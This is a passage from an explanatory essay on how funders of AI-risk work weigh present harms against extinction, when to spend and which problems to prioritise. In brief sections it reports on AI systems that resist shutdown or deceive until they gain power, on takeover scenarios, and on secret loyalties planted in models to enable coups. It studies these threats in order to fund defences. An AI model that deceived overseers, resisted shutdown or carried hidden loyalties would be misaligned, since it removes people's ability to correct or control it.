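| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
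| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only support for the distraction claim is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3, which was larger, found no such effect. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Reading a few headlines about extinction evidently doesn't stop people caring about bias or lost jobs.

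The result is much weaker evidence about funding. A participant can rate both kinds of harm higher, but a funder who gives more to one has less for the other. A handful of people also control most of the money, and they have heard these arguments for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the effect on funding and institutional agendas as an open question. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

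To show that money has moved, a study would have to establish where it would otherwise have gone. Coefficient's main donors also fund global health heavily. If they had never worried about extinction, they might well have bought more malaria nets and given little to people whom algorithms treat unfairly. It is more plausible that long-term risks divert attention from present harms in government, where the same ministers and officials deal with both. Still, the total amount of political attention can grow. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that American state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them. That count doesn't show which harms the bills addressed.

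### What experts disagree about

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, to find the beliefs behind the dispute. Their opinions fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and want more caution.

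The clusters overlap considerably. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Some answers varied widely by profession. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

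Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea behind Bostrom's warning about machines that resist shutdown. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI also probably read more about its dangers. Field gave each participant one of four short texts as well, and none clearly changed people's opinions. A short text is a weak test, but the result doesn't support ignorance as the main explanation for scepticism.

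The percentages are a poor guide to the whole profession. Field invited 1,090 people, and the roughly one in ten who replied may have done so because the subject already interested them. Only about ten were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

### Work that both sides could support

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that researchers focused on present harms and those focused on long-term risks should work together, because decisions about a technology now can limit later choices. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people settle on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, someone who wants evidence of discrimination and someone who wants early warning of systems that resist control could both support a law that makes companies report serious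 AI incidents.

Present harms may also increase long-term risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how existing systems could worsen other threats to humanity, though it doesn't estimate how likely these effects are. For instance, disinformation that destroys trust in health agencies could make an engineered pandemic deadlier. A flawed and not very intelligent program could also start a nuclear war if someone connected it to the weapons, according to an essay in Noema. A donor who cares only about extinction therefore has some reason to fund work on present harms. In many cases, though, fighting disinformation probably lowers the risk less than spending the same money on vaccines would.

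In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) prefer to treat AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine. They fear that defining the field by extinction risk will exclude people who work on safety for other reasons, and will turn those who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general. They searched two databases in November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and sorted the resulting 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes the papers on malevolent superintelligence.

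This is good evidence that much safety research has nothing to do with extinction. However, searching for words such as "robust" favours work on reliability, and the review largely leaves out the preprints and online forums where people concerned about extinction often publish, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. A large number of papers on a topic also does not show that the topic deserves more money, since topics become less neglected as more is published on them.

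#### Resilience and "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did. They call a catastrophe caused by a misaligned system a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could establish whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk in this sense, because no measurement could resolve the uncertainty about it.

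Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for doubt is that organisations test a system on small tasks before they trust it with large ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. A deceptive system, however, might behave well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix.

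They would also reject the cost-per-life table above, because they think there are no similar past events or precise models from which to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Price answers that people who have to choose must work with rough estimates, since doing nothing is also a choice. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* instead disputes the assumption of gradual progress. The project's staff expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to pass the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor take for granted. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic partly supports their view, although fast progress inside a laboratory doesn't mean that hospitals or banks will adopt the results quickly.

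Narayanan and Kapoor's policy proposals are useful even if their forecast is wrong. They want governments to build resilience, and they group the measures by whether they would help in every future. Protecting the free press, training officials in AI, setting up early-warning systems and shielding whistleblowers would help whether AI turns out to be ordinary or superintelligent. Releasing powerful models openly might not, because it gives defenders better tools and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology but would also make a dangerous system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor see no compromise on such measures that would satisfy both people who expect ordinary AI and people who expect superintelligence. They think compromise is healthy in research funding, and they want more studies of how criminals actually use AI.

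Although these measures are widely acceptable, governments do little about them. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals, schools and many others to act together, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. Foundations could therefore do a lot of good by paying for the coordination that governments neglect. But a funder still has to choose among measures that help in every future, such as deciding whether screening orders for synthetic DNA or supporting local newspapers needs the next million dollars more.

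### The OpenAI Foundation's mixture

The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme combines both kinds of concern. Zaremba recalls that OpenAI's early staff thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment. The Foundation now counts that as only part of the work and has chosen four areas in which it sees large near-term risks and a chance to have an immediate effect:

- **Biological threats.** The Foundation prefers defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, along with early detection of outbreaks.
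- **Cyber attacks.** It plans to help important organisations that can't afford the defences that large companies buy for themselves.
- **Model safety.** It wants independent bodies to evaluate AI systems, public infrastructure for checking them in use, and more research on alignment.
- **Young people.** It will begin with independent research on how AI affects learning, development and relationships, as a basis for product standards and for decisions by schools and families.

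A donor worried about extinction could reasonably fund the first three areas, while the fourth mainly concerns harms from products that children use today. Much of the work on biological and cyber threats would be useful whether the priority is extinction or present harms. Cleaner air, for example, prevents ordinary infections even if no terrorist ever uses AI to design a virus. The programme's announcement gave no breakdown of its first grants, so the funding may not be split evenly across the four areas.

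The four areas leave out much of what worries the Foundation's likely critics. A separate programme covers lost jobs, but the four areas omit discrimination, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the working conditions of people who label data for AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor think systemic harms of this kind matter far more than catastrophes if AI is a normal technology. Zaremba says the Foundation will expand into other areas over time.

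Biological and cyber attacks come mostly from criminals and hostile states, but many of the missing harms come from companies and governments that use AI to advance their own interests, often legally. The most awkward omission is the concentration of power in a few AI companies, because the Foundation's own wealth depends on the value of one of them. Donors who hold no AI shares are better placed to fund work on this problem, and their money is likely to achieve more there than in areas the Foundation already plans to fund.

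## Spend now or save for later

A funder who has decided which dangers to work on must also decide when to spend. Waiting lets the funder earn interest and learn more about what is worth funding. But if transformative AI arrives before the funder spends the savings, they may do little to prepare for it.

### What makes early or late work worth more

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that people see distant threats poorly. A researcher might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that the danger lay elsewhere, that policy work mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of what it would be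 worth later, when people would also have better tools.

Ord gave several reasons for starting early. Correcting a field's direction early keeps more people from spending years on the wrong thing. Training a researcher or improving an organisation early leaves more time to benefit from it. Recruiting makes the field grow, and Ord thought an hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours of later work, at least until the movement had reached most of the people likely to join. Some research also has to happen in stages, each building on the last, so extra staff at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this last reason, because the business examples he knew covered a couple of years at most.

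His advice in 2014 was to build up people, money and influence first and leave most of the specific research for later decades. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. By his reasoning, the advice should shift towards technical work as that date approaches, and forecasts have since moved to earlier dates.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason to do specific research early. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on safety by then, so each extra year of work makes more difference. And only people working now can help in that case, while many others will have time to help if AI comes late. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at the 50 years after that:

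value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = (chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (usefulness of today's work if soon ÷ usefulness if later) × (total work done if later ÷ total work done if soon)

The median guesses of a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, preparing for early arrival does about three times as much good as preparing for later arrival, even though early arrival is less than a quarter as likely.

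This leaves out the way work attracts more work. Cotton-Barratt therefore tried the opposite extreme, in which adding 1% to all the work done so far on a problem keeps the total 1% higher permanently. A single ratio, past work on "later" divided by past work on "soon", then replaces the last two. His colleagues estimated it at 3. The product is 0.66, so by this estimate "later" work is about 1.5 times as valuable as "soon" work.

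The individual guesses varied so much that, in the calculation without growth, combining the lowest gives 0.1 and combining the highest about 150. The most outdated input is the chance of early arrival. If his colleagues had thought the two periods equally likely, the results would have been 15 and 3, both favouring "soon".

Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid such work because they fear embarrassment. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for something with a 1% chance of happening will almost certainly look foolish afterwards, even if the preparation was sensible.

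### How much to spend each year

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagine one funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. She can buy research, which helps people make a system safe, or influence over those who build it. Whatever she doesn't spend earns a return. Research and influence together make up "preparedness", and the chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve. At low preparedness extra work achieves little, in the middle it achieves a lot, and near the top it achieves little again. She chooses her yearly spending to maximise the sum, over all future years, of:

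chance that AGI arrives that year × chance that it goes well, given preparedness × discount

The discount rate is 2% a year, mainly to account for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admits he thought about some for only five minutes. The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows at 20% a year at first and eventually at 8.5%. Doubling a year's research budget produces 23% more research, and doubling the budget for influence produces 15% more influence. Influence loses half its value in under three years.

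The table shows the best average share of her money to spend each year between 2022 and 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived immediately.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Even chance of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Funders were then spending at most about 3% a year. Compared with spending a steady 4%, the best schedule raises the chance of success by 39% if AGI arrives by 2030 and is moderately hard to make safe, but by less than 2% if it arrives by 2050 and is very hard to make safe.

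Nobody knows which cell of the table is right. Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random and looked for the rate that did best on average. The best rate was 4–6% a year if it had to stay constant, or about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards if it could change. These figures come from a small number of runs, but they are a better guide than the 35%, which requires confidence that AGI is both near and hard to make safe.

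The answer also depends on how much money there is and how quickly it grows, not only on when AGI arrives. A rich funder spends quickly because she can reach the steep part of the S-curve at once, while a poorer one saves until she can reach it. A higher discount rate also speeds up spending. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought 2% was much too high for the risk of catastrophes unrelated to AI, and a lower figure would favour saving. Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is its poor treatment of research funded by others. They also assume that spending can't delay AGI.

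Another model gives lower spending rates. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, donors invest everything while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, then spend about 3% a year as the median date for AGI approaches. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* reports that the best rate stays below 5% even if AGI is likely to come early, but adds that the model is wrong. The rates are probably lower partly because these donors also want money left for good works after AGI, whereas Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about whether AGI goes well.

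### A two-period example

A much smaller model shows how the chance of early arrival and other funders' plans affect the answer. Suppose a funder has $100 million and can spend it in the next two years or in the two years after that. Savings grow by 20% in between. Other funders spend $100 million in the first period. Progress in each period rises with the logarithm of what the whole field spends, and spending in the second period achieves nothing if transformative AI has already arrived. She should divide her money so that the next dollar does equal expected good in both periods:

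1 ÷ field's spending now = (1 − chance of early arrival) × 1.2 ÷ field's spending later

The table shows how much of her $100 million she should spend now.

| Chance that AI arrives before the second period | Others spend nothing later | Others spend $100 million later | Others spend $300 million later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $42 million | $100 million |
| 20% | $11 million | $57 million | $100 million |
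| 50% | $33 million | $89 million | $100 million |
| 80% | $67 million | $100 million | $100 million |

In the middle column, raising the chance of early arrival from zero to 50% doubles what she should spend now. But if other funders are about to triple their spending, she should spend everything now even if she is certain that AI will not arrive early.

The case for waiting is stronger if she would learn how to spend the money better. If two years of learning doubled the progress any budget achieves, a 50% chance of early arrival would give the same answers as the 0% row. Ord suggested that waiting several decades might make work ten times as productive. If she gained that much in two years, which is unlikely, she should save everything in the middle column unless the chance of early arrival was above 82%.

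### Money from AI company shares

In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who normally gives away half his income, considered giving some of his savings as well, because many Anthropic employees shared his outlook and might soon have a great deal to donate. In his example, he has $200,000 to give to a charity that will get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. If he gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If he splits it evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million and $10.1 million. The second $100,000 would add 9% to this year's budget but only 1% to next year's.

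A prediction market then put Anthropic's listing around June 2027. The company went public in November 2026 at $1.5 trillion, five times the valuation Kaufman had used. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. If the founders gave away a tenth of the $112 billion each year, their annual giving would be about six times what the thirteen grantmakers in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. Much of the money may go to global health, animals or causes nobody has yet predicted.

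Coefficient Giving has two main reasons for hurrying. It thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, citing progress in the models, the spread of coding agents, and the revenue growth of AI companies. It also wants organisations to be large enough to use the new money well when it comes. They need months or years to hire and plan, so it values a dollar today more than one in two years. *When you donate can matter more than where* also argues for quick decisions. It cites a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its research. Starting a safety project three months sooner therefore gains as much time as that company could spend on caution before its rivals caught up.

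A reader of Kaufman's argument pointed out that large funders also expect the new money. They should bring their spending forward until a dollar does the same good in either year, which would leave small donors little to gain from timing their gifts. Coefficient has since moved in that direction by rapidly increasing its AI grants. A gift in December 2026 therefore goes to a better-funded field than Kaufman described, and probably does well under nine times as much good as a gift in 2027.

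The argument is also weaker for projects that the new donors are unlikely to support. Another reader doubted that Anthropic's listing would help groups campaigning to pause AI development. If that reader is right, money for these groups will be as scarce in 2028 as it is now, so the argument gives their supporters no reason to donate sooner.

### If the money doesn't come, or comes too fast

Donors who care about AI risk have counted on a new fortune before. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had $32.3 billion, including $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried. His exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of the paper's publication. Without his fortune, the movement's money had grown by about 7% a year since 2015, compared with the 21% they had calculated. In their model, halving the starting money lowers the discounted chance of success from 32% to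 22%. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, describes the movement as still recovering from FTX.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft reported Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. For comparison, *AI stocks could crash* calculated from option prices some years ago that the chip maker Nvidia had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value within a year. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash would hurt the field's existing donors as well as the new ones.

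The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for auditing AI just as the case for auditing became stronger. One of Chen's commenters suggests that a crash might instead make safety funding less urgent, because progress would probably slow. That seems right about self-improving systems in the near future, but it is less convincing about models already in use, since criminals could go on using them after their makers went bankrupt.

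The two-period example gives a rough idea of how much to hold back. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early, and other funders will spend $300 million later, or $60 million if there is a crash. The funder should still spend everything now if the chance of a crash is 10%, but save about $8 million if it is 20%. She would have to hold the reserve in something other than AI shares. Donors who already own AI shares can sell them early even if they give the money away later.

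A better reason to slow down is that organisations use money badly when it comes too quickly. Cook and Corlouer guess that doubling a year's research budget yields 23% more research. If so, a field that spent two years' money in one would get 1.23 years' progress instead of two. Spending that fast would be worthwhile only if AI had more than a 77% chance of arriving before the second year. Ord also warned that a movement that recruits too fast may lose its core values or become more likely to collapse. Grantmakers, who are already scarce, would also have less time to check each proposal. Grants that run for several years avoid part of the problem, because a group can start hiring at once without spending the whole sum in its first year.

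### Planning for an uncertain date

Some of the newest evidence on timelines comes from METR, which measures AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, time horizons would reach a month of full-time work by autumn 2027 and a year by autumn 2028.

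The trend may not extend to all of a researcher's work. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This kind of judgement is hard to train because nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

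METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before has also changed some forecasts. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that he now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he previously thought. He changed his mind less about whether progress would then keep accelerating up to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

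Earlier in 2026, Ord's *Broad Timelines* had argued that funders should plan for a wide range of dates. His median for transformative AI was 2038, and he gave an 80% chance that it would arrive between 3 and 100 years after he wrote. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* who is well known for expecting early arrival, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work. Yet he gave only a 28% chance that it would arrive during the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and a 24% chance that it would take more than three terms.

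On both forecasts, the chance of AI arriving within two years is below a third, which suggests that the upper rows of the two-period table are more relevant. The case for spending quickly in 2026 therefore depends more on the money that other donors may soon bring than on AI arriving before 2029. Someone who accepts Mowshowitz's extrapolation would disagree and give the lower rows the most weight.

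Uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive increases the value of robust projects, which help whether it comes early or late. If there is a 30% chance that it arrives within three years, a project that helps only in that case must do more than three times as much good then to be as valuable as one that helps whenever AI comes. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of research on urgent problems, which trains people who can turn to other questions if AI takes longer. Detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon, while building an AI safety community in China would probably help only if it comes late.

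A slow project can still be a good choice. *Broad Timelines* gives the example of a book that needs five years to have an effect. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives early.

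A funder who is sure of the wrong date loses more if AGI arrives earlier than she expects than if it arrives later. In an extension of Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder nearly certain of a middling date who learns that AGI is coming soon, and changes her spending accordingly, raises her chance of success by 40%. Learning that it is coming late raises it by only 20%. This is a reason to give early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would. Ord agrees that work aimed at early arrival has advantages, being more concrete and more neglected, but told Wiblin in August 2026 that the field as a whole still needs a balanced set of projects. Coefficient divides its staff in a similar way, with one team planning for arrival within a few years while others hedge across a range of dates.

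## Alignment first, or a wider list of problems

A funder who cares only about advanced AI still has to decide which of its problems to work on. Some people in the field would put nearly everything into alignment. Others think the world could go badly wrong even with perfectly obedient AI, so they want money and staff for a longer list of problems.

### The case for alignment first

Suppose a company builds an AI system far more capable than people. If its goals conflict with people's goals and it can stop anyone from correcting it, people lose the chance to fix that mistake or any other, and their earlier work on poverty, fair taxes or space law is wasted. If the system does what people want, it can help with all those problems, and it may do in weeks what would take today's researchers decades. Either way, working on those problems now seems to add little.

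In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say this view is common among people who expect superintelligence, but they reject it. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of alignment research, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, for the idea that the outcome is "all or nothing".

The argument can be written as a product:

expected value of the future = chance that people keep control × value of the future if they do

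Suppose a future in which people have lost control has a value of 0, and the best future they could achieve has a value of 1. If people have an 80% chance of keeping control, and the future would be worth 0.9 if they did, then removing the whole risk of losing control adds 0.18 to the expected value. Making the future under human control as good as possible adds only 0.08. If the chance of keeping control is 30%, the gains are 0.63 and 0.03. Alignment therefore comes first for someone who believes that people may well lose control and that things will go very well if they keep it. Most advocates of a wider list agree about the danger but doubt that things would go so well if people kept control.

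### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who wrote the paper at the research group Forethought, base their case on how fast AI research effort is growing. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Each year, AI companies get about ten times as much work of a given quality from the same computing power as they did the year before, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these make AI research effort grow about 25-fold a year. If these trends hold, total research effort would grow at something like that rate once AI systems do as much research as people.

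A century of progress would fit into a decade even if growth were much slower than *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projects for the ten years after AI matches human researchers. The paper uses an economic model in which discoveries get harder to find and extra researchers increasingly duplicate each other's work. The table compares the projected growth with the growth that a century of progress in a decade would require.

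| Case | Growth in research effort per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for a century of progress | About 2-fold | 600-fold |
| Needed if experiments and equipment slow research down | About 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Conservative projection | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Aggressive projection | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

The conservative projection assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. The aggressive projection assumes that AI does speed up its own improvement, which MacAskill and Moorhouse thought about as likely as not. One passage of the paper gives the conservative figure as ten billion-fold, but fivefold annual growth over ten years comes to about 10 million-fold. Even the lower figure is a thousand times the stricter requirement.

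A larger doubt is whether thinking can replace experiments. Even a million tireless researchers would have to wait to see how patients in a drug trial respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the pace of progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth even if medicine made no progress. They also expect AI to design much better experiments. Averaging makes a century of progress easier to reach, but it weakens the link to the dangers they describe, because a century of progress in mathematics would not by itself produce drone armies or asteroid mines.

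MacAskill and Moorhouse see a danger in technology speeding up while people and institutions don't. If the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Leaders would have had a tenth of the time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important developments that people would have to handle at this pace "grand challenges".

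| Grand challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned systems outwit people and seize control |
| Highly destructive technologies | A large aircraft hangar could hold one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth |
| Concentration of power | A ruler replaces soldiers and officials with machines that obey only him |
| Lock-in of values | A regime preserves its ideology by copying loyal AI officials unchanged |
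| AI agents and digital minds | Companies create vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether they can suffer |
| Space governance | One country or company claims the solar system's resources before others can reach them |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that take shortcuts on safety grow faster than careful ones |
| Damage to public reasoning | Cheap, skilful persuasion spreads falsehoods, or makes people distrust good advice |
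| Abundance | AI creates enormous wealth, but only a few people benefit |
| Unknown unknowns | Researchers make discoveries that nobody has yet imagined |

Alignment research directly addresses only the top row, although aligned AI could help with many of the others.

### What could go wrong with aligned AI

#### Seizure of power by a small group

An aligned system does what people intend, which leaves open whose intentions it follows. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, point out that even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers who may refuse to cooperate. AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace these people with machines loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could order its AI researchers to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later models, including those an army eventually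 buys. A few people could also keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves. People attempting a coup might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

The three researchers propose auditing models for secret loyalties, preventing insiders from tampering with training, monitoring how AI systems behave, and being open about what they can do. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds training AI to follow the law, building data centres in several democracies, and protecting whistleblowers. It counts only a few dozen people working on the problem. As of September 2025, it had identified only one public grant round, worth $4 million. By comparison, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control.

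Despite this neglect, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind without working on it directly, because a badly planned effort could backfire. Publicity might lead ambitious people to consider seizing power, and government oversight that prevents a company from doing so could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves.

Preventing coups could also conflict with preventing AI takeover. *AI-enabled coups* argues that work on preventing coups is worthwhile even if a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people do it. An online commenter replied that, on this assumption, a coup might be welcome if it ended the race to build AI and so prevented an AI takeover. Losing a tenth of the future's value would be a smaller expected loss than a risk above 10% of losing all of it.

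This reasoning holds only if the coup prevents an AI takeover that would otherwise have happened. Another commenter noted that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, since most of the people who could supervise it oppose him. If the AI does give him power, alignment was probably going well, and the coup prevented little. Still, a funder should check how each measure against coups affects the risk of AI takeover. Audits probably reduce both risks, while putting one group in charge of all AI development could reduce competition but make a coup easier.

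#### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence over companies and governments without a coup or a disobedient machine. People have this influence through their votes and what they buy, but also because these institutions cannot work without them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour. A government that depends on workers' taxes has reason to keep them healthy and educated, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

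These protections weaken if AI does the work. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. A government that taxes AI profits can neglect its citizens, as some oil-rich states do. Even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks, people as a whole may lose their say. In the milder version, people remain rich but have little influence over where the economy goes. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

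Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would leave people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. They suggest measuring the problem first, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Their other ideas include legal requirements for human oversight and AI delegates that represent ordinary people's interests. But they admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

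Few groups specialise in the problem. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* lists only four organisations where people might be able to research it, and one of them is Coefficient Giving, a funder with many other interests. The guide mainly recommends more research, on the grounds that it is unclear how likely the danger is and which measures would help.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. This seems a real weakness, because voters who are losing their jobs could interrupt the process while governments still need their taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the companies that gain from automation will have more and more money to shape laws and public opinion. The outcome may depend on whether voters act before that influence becomes too strong,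 which is a good reason to start measuring early.

#### The moral status of AI systems

AI systems may be able to suffer or have interests that matter morally. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility of this by about 2035. It considers two capacities that might be enough for moral status: consciousness, and "robust agency", which involves certain advanced forms of planning and reasoning. For each capacity, the estimate depends on how likely it is to be enough and how likely some AI systems are to have it. Someone who is 90% sure that consciousness is enough, and thinks there is a 10% chance that some AI systems will be conscious, should accept a 9% chance that some will matter morally for that reason alone.

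Alignment could hide whether AI systems have feelings, because a company could train its models to want to serve and to deny having feelings, whether or not they have any. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to breeding chickens to grow as fast as possible. Giving AI systems too much moral consideration would also be harmful. People might sacrifice their own interests for machines that feel nothing, and giving every copy of an AI system a vote would hand power to whichever system copied itself fastest.

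Long and colleagues want AI companies to acknowledge the question of AI welfare, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. The assessments could adapt methods scientists use to judge whether animals are conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose studying whether some AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts. Such rights might give an AI system less reason to seize power, but they could also make a takeover easier by giving it some power legitimately.

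*Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* describes the digital minds field as extremely neglected compared with AI safety, global health or animal welfare. But according to *Digital minds in 2025*, more AI developers and philanthropic funders now take the subject seriously. *Functional emotions and the Pope’s encyclical on AI* reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, offered fellowships and project grants in 2026. In the interviews for *Digital minds governance*, all 25 experts who discussed international coordination among experts supported it, though specialists usually favour more work in their own field.

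#### The quality of the future

In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, MacAskill argued that humanity could survive and still achieve only a small part of what is possible, because people might make moral mistakes without noticing. Many past societies kept slaves and believed they were decent. If the Romans had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might never have ended.

Suppose the chance of keeping control in the formula for the value of the future is again 80%, but the value of the future if people keep control is only 0.1. Removing the risk of losing control then adds 0.02, while making the future as good as possible adds 0.72, or 36 times as much. With a value of 0.9, alignment added more than twice as much as improving the future.

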